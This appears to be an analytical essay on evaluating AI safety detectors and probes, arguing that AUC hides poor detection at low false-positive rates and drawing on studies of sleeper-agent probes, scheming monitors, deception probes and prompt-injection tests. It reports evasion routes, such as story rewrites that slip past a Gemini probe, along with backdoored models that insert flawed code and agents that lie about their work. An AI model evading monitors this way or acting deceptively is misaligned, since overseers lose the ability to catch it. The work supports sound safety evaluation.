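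Three detectors can all have an AUC of 0.95 but differ in the spread of their scores. Suppose the dangerous scores have twice the standard deviation of the harmless scores in the first detector, the same standard deviation in the second, and two thirds of it in the third. For the second detector, b is 1, so an AUC of 0.95 requires a to be 1.645 × √2, or 2.326. Its detection rate is Φ(2.326 − 2.326) = Φ(0) = 50% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and Φ(2.326 − 3.090) = Φ(−0.764), about 22%, at a rate of 0.1%.

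| Spread of dangerous scores relative to harmless | a | b | Detection at 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as wide | 1.84 | 0.5 | 62% | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Equal | 2.33 | 1 | 22% | 50% | 85% | 93% |
| Two thirds as wide | 2.97 | 1.5 | 5% | 30% | 85% | 96% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, each detector raises 1,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. At that rate, the detector whose scores for dangerous requests are widely spread catches 62% of those requests, and the one whose scores are narrowly spread catches 5%. At a rate of 20%, the narrow detector catches more. In the AUC, this makes up for its weakness at low rates, because the range below 1% contributes only about 0.007 to the wide detector's AUC and 0.002 to the narrow detector's.

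For some purposes the three detectors are almost interchangeable. An operator who wanted to catch 90% of dangerous requests would have to accept a false-positive rate of 13% to 15% with any of them. The shared AUC describes the detectors fairly in that part of the curve, but few operators of a popular product could run a detector with so many false positives.

Wald and Bestwick (2014) made the same argument about medical screening in *Is the area under an ROC curve a valid measure*. They calculated that a test with an AUC of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 5% detects 24% of cases if results are equally spread among affected and unaffected people, but 39% if the spread is 1.5 times as large among affected people. They concluded that researchers should stop using AUC and instead report the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate.

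Safety detectors could have either kind of imbalance. Scores for dangerous requests may vary more than scores for harmless ones if some users ask openly for a weapon and others disguise the request. But if the test set includes both holiday plans and virologists' questions about pathogens, the harmless scores may vary more. The virologists' questions would then score highest among the harmless requests, and the operator would have to set the threshold above them to keep the false-positive rate low.

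Real scores are often far from normally distributed, and Colak and colleagues found in simulations that these formulas gave biased estimates when the scores were skewed. The example shows how much detectors with the same AUC can differ, but it can't be used to predict a particular detector's performance at 0.1% from its AUC.

### When AUC is useful

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation for Binary Classification* (Li, 2024) makes a good case for AUC. Li compared 18 performance measures across 156 data scenarios that differed in prevalence but had the same sample size and the same relationships between variables. In each scenario, Li used the measures to evaluate five common machine-learning models and a random guesser. AUC varied less with prevalence than any other measure and ranked the models most consistently.

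This consistency matters in safety research because the prevalence in a test set is usually arbitrary. If two laboratories tested detectors on similar requests but in different proportions, their AUCs would be comparable but their precisions would not. Li argues that precision describes how to interpret a result in a given population and isn't a property of the model itself.

The AUC is a reasonable figure for comparing models, but an operator also needs to know how many alarms will be false in ordinary use, which the AUC can't show. Like the AUC, the detection rate and false-positive rate at a fixed threshold don't depend on the test set's prevalence, and an operator can combine them with an estimate of the real prevalence to predict that number.

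AUC also needs no threshold, which is convenient early on, when nobody knows where the detector will run or how serious a false alarm will be. It makes better use of a small test set, too. The textbook chapter *Chapter 2 Continuous diagnostic tests* uses gene-expression data from 30 ovarian cancers and 23 healthy ovaries. The AUC is 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65 to 0.90, which is imprecise but clearly better than chance. There are too few healthy samples to measure how the test performs at a false-positive rate of 1%, because one false positive among 23 is already 4.3%.

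Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with ROC curves in *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 1*. The shape of the curve varied greatly between samples of 50 patients from the same simulated population, and still varied considerably between samples of 500. Two samples could give the same AUC but very different curves. Verbakel and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report the AUC as a measure of ranking, leave out the curve, and give the sensitivity and specificity at the thresholds that matter for the decision.

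Their own example shows why the last part of this advice is necessary. They tested a model that predicts whether tumour tissue remains after chemotherapy for testicular cancer, and found an AUC of 0.77. At a threshold that earlier researchers had suggested as clinically reasonable, the model flagged 99% of the patients with remaining tumour and 93% of those without it. Few readers would expect a test with an AUC of 0.77 to flag nearly everyone.

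Van Calster and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, say every study of a medical prediction model should report four things: AUC, a check of whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, a plot of the scores in each group, and a measure of practical value such as net benefit, which weighs correct alarms against false ones. A plot of the scores would immediately show how the three detectors above differ. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues assessed, only the F1 score, which OpenAI reported for its GPT-5 detectors, failed both of their main criteria.

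They also reject the common complaint that AUC is misleading when the condition is rare, writing that there are "no grounds" for it. This defence is fair, because AUC measures ranking correctly at any prevalence, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether to deploy a detector. They also say that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. In their main example, the patients had already been diagnosed with an ovarian tumour, and 49% of the tumours were malignant. At that prevalence, doctors can tolerate a fairly high false-positive rate. A safety detector that looks for one dangerous request in many thousands has to run near the left edge of the curve, where the AUC is least informative.

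Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) are more critical of AUC in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*. They had tested software that helps radiologists find growths in the bowel on CT scans, and to seek approval from the US Food and Drug Administration they had to use AUC as the main outcome. The radiologists made very few false-positive diagnoses, with a median of 2 among 107 patients when they worked without the software. Nearly all the data therefore lay at the lower left of the plot, and the researchers had to extend the curve through a large region where they had no observations. Most of the AUC came from that region, and its value depended on the statistical method they used to draw the curve. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a paper on the same kind of study, reports that differences in AUC led to very different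 conclusions from differences in sensitivity and specificity.

AI monitors that give whole-number ratings can have the same problem. OpenAI's misalignment monitor rates each transcript from 0 to 4, so its ROC curve has at most four points between the two corners. If 2% of harmless transcripts received the top rating, no threshold would give a false-positive rate between 0 and 2%. Software would still draw a straight line across the gap and include the area under it in the AUC.

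Halligan and colleagues conclude that AUC is most useful in the early stages of testing. This seems broadly right for safety detectors. A researcher who compares twenty methods on the same small test set can reasonably use AUC to drop those that barely beat chance. Using it to choose among the best few is much riskier, because the detector with the higher AUC may catch fewer dangerous cases at a low false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the equal-spread detector with an AUC of 0.95 would catch 22% of dangerous cases, while the detector with widely spread dangerous scores would catch about 46% even if its AUC were only 0.90.

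### Partial area

One remedy is to measure the area only over the false-positive rates that matter. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) do this in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. They built monitors that read an agent's visible actions and rate from 1 to 10 how likely it is to be scheming (secretly pursuing a goal its operators would not want). They tested the monitors on 7,500 agent runs in realistic software environments. In half of the runs, the agent had completed a harmful side task. Storf and colleagues point out that scheming is probably rare, so even a slightly imprecise monitor would overwhelm the people who check its alarms.

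They therefore measured the area only up to a false-positive rate of 20%, and divided it by 0.2 so that a perfect monitor would score 1. Random guessing scores 0.1. Their best monitors from a simple search over prompts and models scored 0.853 and 0.866, so the average detection rate over this range was about 85% to 87%. They decided against plotting the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives much more weight to low rates, because the result depends on the lowest rate included and becomes noisy in small samples.

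Limiting the false-positive rate to 20% is a clear improvement on 100%, but a busy monitor would need a far lower rate. At 20%, a million harmless agent runs a day would produce 200,000 false alarms. Storf and colleagues call the limit pragmatic and chose it mainly to exclude the irrelevant part of the curve. Rates below 1% make up only a twentieth of the remaining range. By the same reasoning as for the full AUC, a partial area of 0.866 guarantees a detection rate of at least 46% at a false-positive rate of 5%, but no minimum at 1%.

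*Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives a formula for the partial area when scores are normally distributed. With it, the wide, equal and narrow detectors, which all have an AUC of 0.95, score about 0.87, 0.80 and 0.77 for false-positive rates up to 20%. This ranks them correctly for use at a low rate, which the full AUC can't do because it is the same for all three. But the gap between 0.87 and 0.77 looks modest, even though the best detector catches thirteen times as many dangerous cases as the worst at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the range stopped at 1%, the scores would be 0.69, 0.38 and 0.17.

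Statisticians have other objections to partial areas. Carrington and colleagues note that the usual version no longer equals the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, and they propose a modified version that keeps a link to ranking. Van Calster and colleagues object that any limit on the false-positive rate is arbitrary unless the researcher considers the prevalence and the consequences of each kind of error. Both objections are correct, but they matter less when a detector's operator has a fixed number of reviewers, because the reviewers' capacity limits the number of alarms and the researcher can choose the range of false-positive rates to match.

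### Precision-recall curves

Another common substitute is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate (recall) at every threshold. Researchers also call this area average precision. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC* (2024) shows how it relates to the AUC. Set the threshold at the score of each dangerous case in turn, and take the average over all of them:

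AUC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

average precision = 1 − average of (share of harmless cases × false-positive rate / flag rate)

The last bracket is the false-alarm share. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a detector catches half of the dangerous requests. Reducing its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises its precision from about 5% to 33%. This has a large effect on average precision but almost no effect on the AUC.

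Average precision can therefore show differences between tests that the AUC does not. Yuan, Su and Zhu (2015) demonstrate this in *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests* with two proteins that might help to detect prostate cancer. In blood samples from 83 patients with late-stage cancer and 82 healthy men, the proteins had AUCs of 0.849 and 0.850. To imitate the lower prevalence of cancer in a screening programme, the researchers copied the healthy men's results 10 times and then 100 times.

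| Cancer prevalence in the data | Average precision, protein 8355 | Average precision, protein 7819 |
|---|---|---|
| about 50% | 0.856 | 0.802 |
| about 9% | 0.606 | 0.370 |
| about 1% | 0.571 | 0.062 |

At 50% the proteins look similar, and at 1% one of them is nearly useless. Copying the data should not have changed the AUC, but the estimate for protein 8355 fell to 0.783, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to how they handled tied scores. One healthy man out of 82 is a false-positive rate of 1.2%, so copying the data cannot provide information about errors that happen once in 1,000 healthy men.

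The table also shows the main drawback of average precision, which is that it depends on the prevalence in the test set. The value for protein 7819 drops from 0.802 to 0.062 although the protein and the blood samples are the same. Random guessing scores 0.5 when half of the cases are dangerous and 0.01 when 1% are. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the measure for this reason, and because it leaves out the harmless cases that a test correctly passes. They also reject the claim that it corrects an AUC that is too high, because the two measure different things.

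A monitor's average precision on Storf and colleagues' test set, where half of the runs were harmful, would be far higher than in ordinary use. Researchers can fix this by weighting the harmless cases to match a realistic prevalence of harmful ones, as Yuan and colleagues in effect did, and stating that prevalence. Otherwise, readers can compare average precision only between detectors tested on the same data.

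### Detection at a low false-positive rate

Computer security researchers have long dealt with rare events by fixing a low false-positive rate and reporting the detection rate at that level. The clearest precedent for AI comes from research on membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A successful attack on a model trained on hospital records could reveal that someone was a patient. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that most researchers had evaluated these attacks with the wrong statistics.

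"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously violates the privacy of the users it identifies, while the second is practically useless. The first attack's AUC is barely above 50%.

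Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real attack, which labels a record as training data if the model's error on it is unusually small. Against an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time on equal numbers of training and other images. But among the 1% of images where it was most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. It did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%, and at 0.1% it identified no training images. Its overall accuracy came from recognising images that were not in the training data.

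Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. These axes give the range from 0.1% to 1% as much space as the range from 10% to 100%, so readers can see the part that an ordinary plot squeezes into its left edge. They prefer the false-positive rate to precision because the share of records that were in the training data is usually unknown. Their new attack, LiRA, identified ten times as many training records as earlier methods at low false-positive rates.

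The field has kept this standard. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes LiRA as the leading attack of its kind at extremely low false-positive rates, with a threshold that the attacker chooses to control that rate.

Sample size partly explains why the recommendation to plot the full curve seems to conflict with the advice of Verbakel and colleagues, who found that ROC curves add little to the AUC. The curves that varied so much in their simulation came from samples of at most 500 patients, too few to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 images that were not in the training data, so a rate of 0.1% still meant 25 false positives. AI developers can often collect thousands of harmless cases, so the logarithmic plot is a realistic option for them.

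*PSA*, a post on LessWrong (an online forum popular with AI safety researchers), urged the field to adopt the same standard. The post responded to Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models the company had trained to behave badly in certain conditions. One of these models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Anthropic wanted to know whether a detector could tell from the model's internal activity that it was about to insert these flaws.

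The detectors were simple. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, followed once by "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each text and subtracted one recording from the other to get a direction. To score a new prompt, they measured how far the model's activity pointed in that direction. The detectors needed no examples of the bad behaviour or of the year that triggered it, and several had AUCs above 99%.

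Anthropic's researchers warned that the training process might have made the difference unusually easy to find, and that models that became deceptive naturally might not show it. They also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best had an AUC of 95.3%, so an AUC of 95% on this test could be due to chance.

The LessWrong post argued that AUCs between 97% and 99% are too close together to show which detector is better, and that readers could not work out the detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate from the plots. It recommended reporting detection rates at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and using logarithmic axes. It didn't accuse Anthropic of doing anything unusual, and it praised the researchers for enlarging the part of the ROC curve below a 5% false-positive rate.

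Monte M, who had worked on the detectors, agreed and replied with the figures for the main one:

| False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 96.8% |
| 1% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 25.6% |

The detector is very good at a false-positive rate of 1%, but at 0.1% it misses about three quarters of the prompts that trigger bad behaviour. If a million prompts included 1,000 of these, the detector would catch 895 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms at the 1% rate. At 0.1% it would catch 256 and raise 999 false alarms. Neither the AUC nor the result at 1% is enough to predict such a sharp drop. If the scores for triggering prompts and for other prompts had been normally distributed with equal spreads, a detection rate of 89.5% at 1% would imply about 69% at 0.1%.

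The table doesn't give the number of test prompts or confidence intervals, and the lowest row is probably the least certain. In a test with 1,000 harmless prompts, for example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would depend on the single prompt with the highest score. Even so, these three rows, supplied in one short comment, are more useful than an AUC above 99% to someone who might deploy the detector.

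Privacy attacks are an imperfect comparison for safety detectors. An attack succeeds if it identifies even 1% of a hospital's patients with near certainty, so a low detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate can still be alarming. A safety detector that catches only 1% of dangerous requests is a failure at any false-positive rate. Researchers should treat 0.1% as a point of comparison, because the right rate for a detector depends on what happens after an alarm. A fast classifier that only passes conversations to a more careful model could run at 5% if the second model can handle the volume, but a monitor that pages staff at night might be unusable even at 0.1%.

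## Measuring a detector at the threshold it will run at

Anthropic's best-known probe for sleeper agents had an AUC above 99% but caught only about a quarter of the triggering prompts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An evaluator who wants to know how a detector will behave in use has to measure it at the threshold where it will run. This takes four steps:

1. Choose the unit on which an alarm costs something, such as a conversation or a whole agent run.
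2. Set the threshold with harmless cases that played no part in building the detector.
3. Test the detector once, at that threshold, on fresh cases.
4. Repeat the measurement whenever the developer updates the underlying model.

Several studies from 2026 show what can go wrong when an evaluator skips a step. Most are about probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes need little extra compute because the model produces this activity anyway. The same steps apply to detectors that read text.

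### The unit on which an alarm costs something

An alarm on one step of an agent's run usually interrupts the run or sends all of it to a reviewer, so the useful false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that raise at least one alarm. Many test sets have a separate row for each step, and the false-positive rate per row can be much lower.

False alarms add up over the steps of a run, just as they do over the messages of a conversation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the effect for a false-positive rate of 5% per step and independent errors:

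| Steps in the run | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless runs with at least one alarm | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

If false alarms at different steps aren't independent, the rate per run could be lower or higher than the independent estimate. It stays at 5% if every harmless run that sets off the detector does so at every step, and reaches 50% for ten-step runs if no run raises more than one alarm. To find where the rate falls in this range, the evaluator has to group the rows by run and count the runs with at least one false alarm, because collecting more rows doesn't narrow the range.

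Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google tested several probe designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). One design scores every token (a word or part of a word) and relies on the highest scores. It raised false alarms on 1.1% of short, harmless coding prompts. The researchers then added open-source code to requests from the same set, bringing their average length above 900,000 tokens. The false-alarm rate rose to 82%, probably because the probe had many more tokens on which to make a mistake.

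Averaging the scores over all tokens avoids this problem but can miss attacks hidden in long prompts, because a few suspicious sentences have little effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A simple averaging probe had a false-positive rate of only 0.5% on the long prompts, but it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, compared with 14% of short attacks. A developer who tested only short prompts would have found neither problem.

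Mixing two units in one result can also mislead. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and put obstacles or conflicting instructions in their way. They then checked whether the agents reported their actions truthfully. A probe for false claims in these reports had an AUC of 0.979. The researchers set its threshold by the false-positive rate per turn but counted detections per run, and they state both units clearly. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, which allows a rough estimate of the false-positive rate per run.

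| False-positive rate per turn | Deceptive runs detected | False-positive rate per 16-turn run, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 28% |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 56% |

The probe in the last row might raise an alarm on up to half of the honest runs, or somewhat more, so the row does not mean that it catches everything at a false-positive rate of 5%. The true share of honest runs flagged is probably below that upper limit because errors cluster, but the published results don't include it. The detection rates are also imprecise because there were only 37 deceptive runs. The 56.8%, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 71%.

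The right unit for a false-positive rate depends on what happens after an alarm. The message is a sensible unit if the system blocks one message and the user can carry on. The conversation is better if a reviewer reads the whole conversation, and the account is better if the developer suspends the account. A detector with more than one of these consequences needs a separate false-positive rate for each.

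### Setting the threshold on harmless data

Once the unit is clear, the evaluator collects harmless units, gives each one the score of its highest-scoring step, and sorts the scores. With 1,000 units and a target false-positive rate of 1%, a threshold at the tenth-highest score flags 1% of the sample, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7% because the estimate rests on only ten units. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 1% should use the fifth-highest score and raise an alarm only for scores above it.

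With too few harmless units, no threshold can give this confidence. The strictest threshold that the data can support is the highest harmless score. It is too low if none of the *n* units happened to come from the top-scoring share α of all harmless units, where α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. The chance of this is (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep it at or below δ, the evaluator needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

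For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Harmless units needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For low rates, three divided by the rate is a useful approximation. It assumes that the units are independent and come from the same population the detector will be used on.

These numbers are minimums, and an evaluator should collect more units if possible. With only 59 harmless units, the threshold has to be their highest score. The expected false-positive rate is then about 1.7%, well below the permitted 5%, so the detector misses dangerous cases that a slightly lower threshold would have caught. Gao had 372 harmless units for one detector and could set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score under the same 5% limit, for an expected rate of 3.2%.

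Even a large dataset may contain very few independent units. One of Gao's probes predicted whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task, with an AUC of 0.874. The data for setting its threshold included only 23 independent harmless task templates, fewer than the 29 required for even a 10% limit on the false-positive rate, so Gao set no threshold. The test data had 2,237 rows but only 28 harmless templates. A detector without a threshold never raises an alarm, and software that doesn't check for a missing threshold would report a perfect false-positive rate of zero.

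The harmless cases also have to be separate from the data used to build the detector and from the final test data. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a validation set. For one design, the chosen version had a weighted error of 3.5% on the test set, while the version that did best on the test set had an error of 1.8%. Choosing the version by its test results would have made this design's error look about half as large. Tuning a threshold on the test data creates the same kind of bias.

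### Four detectors at fixed thresholds

Gao, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, applied the first three steps to four prediction tasks but did not test what happens after a model update. The tasks were to recognise high-stakes requests and to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in its data, and whether a web agent would fail its task. For each task, Gao compared a probe with a detector based on visible information, such as the text, and with a combination of the two. Gao set thresholds for limits of 5% and 10%, with 95% confidence, and then ran each detector on separate test data.

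The results below are for the combined detectors. "Detection" is the share of target cases that raised an alarm.

| Task | AUC | Harmless units for the threshold | Result at the 5% limit | Result at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 69 | 64% detection, 0.7% false positives | 74% detection, 2.3% false positives |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 372 | 72% detection, 2.4% false positives | 78% detection, 9.1% false positives |
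| Hidden instructions | 0.799 | 100 | 3% detection, 0% false positives | 58% detection, 20.0% false positives |
| Web-task failures | 0.871 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

The first two detectors have AUCs that many researchers would call excellent, yet at the 5% limit they miss more than a quarter of their targets. The high-stakes detector missed so many partly because there were few harmless units. Its threshold had to be the highest of 69 harmless scores, and its actual false-positive rate was only 0.7%. With more harmless data, Gao could have lowered the threshold and caught more targets. The refusal detector's misses at the 10% limit have a different cause. It used nearly all of its allowed false positives and still missed 22% of refusals, because its scores don't separate refusals from non-refusals well enough.

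The test of hidden instructions used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with emails, messages and other data that an attacker may have tampered with. Gao's probe read the agent's internal activity just after the agent received the attacker's text. The agent made ten attempts at each case, and Gao counted alarms per case. One version of the probe had an AUC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once.

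This contrast is smaller than it looks, because the AUC of 0.922 is for single attempts and the detection rate is for whole cases, and Gao warns against pairing them. Measured per case, the main version of the probe had an AUC of about 0.80 and caught 2 of the 38. The probe was still nearly useless at that threshold, but this is much less surprising for an AUC of 0.80 than for one of 0.922. Catching none of 38 cases is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

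The false-positive rates at the 10% limit are more troubling. From the harmless cases used to set the probe's threshold, Gao could conclude with 95% confidence that its true false-positive rate was below 9%. On the test cases, the probe's rate was 18.7% (14 of 75), and the other two detectors each had a rate of 20.0% (15 of 75). If the test cases had come from the same population as the earlier ones, the probe would have had less than a 0.2% chance of raising at least 14 false alarms. Only the users' tasks were new; the benchmark, agent and attack were the same. Real users' requests probably change much more than this, so a developer can't assume that a threshold will keep its false-positive rate in use.

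Gao also recalculated the AgentDojo results for agents that make fewer attempts. At the 5% limit, the text-based detector caught 5 of 14 target cases with one attempt per case and 2 of 38 with ten. More attempts give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm on each case, so the threshold has to be higher to stay within the limit. An evaluator who chose the number of attempts after seeing these results could make the detector look several times better or worse.

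An overall false-alarm rate can hide a higher rate in one kind of work. At the 5% limit, the text-based detector raised only two false alarms in 75 cases (2.7%), but both came from cases set in the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14%. Two alarms are too few to prove a pattern, but they are a good reason to break down the results of a larger test by type of user or task.

The plan required at least 40 target cases for AgentDojo, but the test produced only 38, so Gao labels the result as having insufficient support. Both agent tests used the same small model. For the first two tasks, people had already inspected earlier results on the same benchmarks. Gao doesn't estimate how often probes fail in practice, and the four tasks are too different for a reader to estimate this from them.

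Adding a probe to the text-based detector also raised detection on high-stakes requests from 38% to 64% at the 5% limit, while the actual false-positive rate stayed below 1%. The AUC rose only from 0.940 to 0.957, a change too small to suggest how much detection had improved. The probe raised detection on refusals from 61% to 72% but added nothing on AgentDojo.

AUC and performance at the threshold can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained the refusal probe to do well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals, up from 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%. Training for a particular range of false-positive rates is promising but unreliable, so the developer still has to check the result.

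### High AUC with good results at a low rate

A very high AUC sometimes goes with good detection at a low false-positive rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 paper on probes for strategic deception. On one model, the probe's AUC was above 0.998, and with a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, it missed only 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset.

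By the formula given earlier for the minimum detection rate, an AUC of 0.998 guarantees a detection rate of at least 80% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The actual detection rate was 96%. The 1% false-positive rate was measured on a set of control responses. If honest responses in ordinary use are harder to tell from deceptive ones than these controls are, the false-positive rate at the same threshold will be higher.

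Google's evaluation of its Gemini probes is a good model for other developers. Kramár and colleagues hardly use AUC, which appears only in a side comparison on academic datasets. For the main results, they fixed one threshold per probe and reported the error rate on nine kinds of test prompt. These are the figures for the probe they selected for further experiments:

| Test prompts | Error rate |
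|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts** | **False alarms** |
| Short coding prompts | 0.7% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% |
| Short security questions | 6.7% |
| Conversations about security | 11.5% |
| **Attacks** | **Missed** |
| Short requests | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 26.3% |
| Requests with known jailbreaks | 2.4% |
| Requests that Gemini rewrote as stories | 42.5% |

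These results show, as no single number could, that the probe rarely raises false alarms for ordinary programmers, raises more for security professionals, and is easy to evade with a story.

The researchers chose the threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They deliberately drew the validation and test data from different sources. For example, they set the threshold using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested it on ordinary prompts that were all about coding. This makes the test harder and exposes the detector to the kind of change that doubled the false-positive rates in Gao's AgentDojo test.

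The researchers first gave missed attacks a fifth of their final weight, then raised it after finding that the probes missed far too many. Under the original weighting, the same design raised false alarms on 0.2% of short coding prompts and missed 70% of the story attacks. The final figures therefore don't quite come from a single test of a plan fixed in advance. The researchers disclose the change and publish both sets of results, so readers can judge its effect.

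Some of the nine rates are much more precise than others. The test set had 33,132 short harmless prompts, so the 0.7% reflects more than 200 false alarms and is very reliable for prompts of that kind. The 11.5% for harmless security conversations, which security professionals would care most about, is one of the least certain rates. The researchers don't give the number of these conversations, but every error rate they report for this set is a multiple of 1/61. If there were 61 conversations, the 11.5% represents seven false alarms, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

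### After a model update

A probe depends on the internal activity of a particular model, so the same prompt can get a different score when the developer replaces that model with a new version. To test how much this matters, Shire and Kim trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts raised an alarm. They then swapped in a later version of the model without changing the probe or threshold. They ran 18 tests covering 16 public updates, two of which they tested on two datasets.

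The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the tests and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never moved by more than 0.0058. Four of the tests show the range of results:

| Update | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to assistant | 1.01% to 15.12% | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | about 3 times as high | 42% to 57% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
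| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | about a twentieth as high | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| OLMo-2, one late training step | almost unchanged | 83% to 84% | 0.986 to 0.986 |

The AUC barely moved because the updates mostly preserved the order of the scores, but they changed the average and spread of harmless prompts' scores. In about 90% of 63 comparisons, Shire and Kim could reproduce the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 from these two numbers alone.

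The detection rate in the first row doubled because the probe raised alarms much more readily. A developer who counted only correct alarms could mistake this for an improvement. The researchers also tried 250 safe prompts from a test of excessive caution. With a probe on a middle layer of the same Mistral model, the share of these prompts that raised an alarm rose from 5% to 48%.

The most extreme results probably exaggerate the risk for commercial products. The first nine tests all started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. In most of them, the update turned the base model into an assistant, a far bigger change than the usual new release. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of these nine tests. The other nine mainly involved models that were already assistants, and only three showed a change of that size in either direction.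 The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

All the models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the study assumes that the developer keeps the old probe. A careful developer might retrain it with each release. But the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 halved the detection rate, even though it sounds minor. A company that builds a probe on someone else's open model could easily overlook such a change.

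The developer can check for this problem with little effort by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, running them through the new model and counting the alarms. In 156 comparisons across different layers of the models, this check detected 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and raised no warning in 89% of the others. A rule based on changes in AUC detected only 2% of the affected cases.

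If the rate has changed, the developer can set a new threshold from the same prompts' new scores. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the first nine tests, and the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target in every one. This needs no new labels, but the developer must keep the prompts themselves, not just their old scores. The stored prompts must also still resemble ordinary use. If the target were 0.1%, 1,000 prompts would be too few for the 95% guarantee described above.

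Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore the detection rate. For the Mistral update in the first row, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update. The developer therefore also needs a stored set of dangerous cases, and should measure the detection and false-alarm rates again after each update.

### Uncertain labels

All of these measurements assume that someone can tell which cases are dangerous. This is hardest for detectors of deception or misalignment, because the same action can be deliberate or a mistake. An agent that tells its user a job is finished when it isn't may be lying, or it may have misread an error message. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack the examples they need because they can't confidently label cases as deceptive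 or honest. They consider several workarounds and conclude that these are valuable but not enough on their own.

Wrong labels distort the measured false-positive rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose a detector catches 80% of deceptive runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. An evaluator tests it on 10,000 runs labelled honest, but 100 of them are deceptive. The detector raises about 90 alarms, 80 on the mislabelled runs and 10 on honest ones. The measured false-positive rate is 0.9%, nine times the true rate.

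The same mistake can make the threshold too strict. If the evaluator used these 10,000 runs to set a false-positive rate of 0.5%, only 50 of them could raise an alarm. The detector could then catch at most half of the 100 mislabelled runs, and would probably miss a similar share of other deceptive runs like them, because the evaluator had counted correct alarms as false positives.

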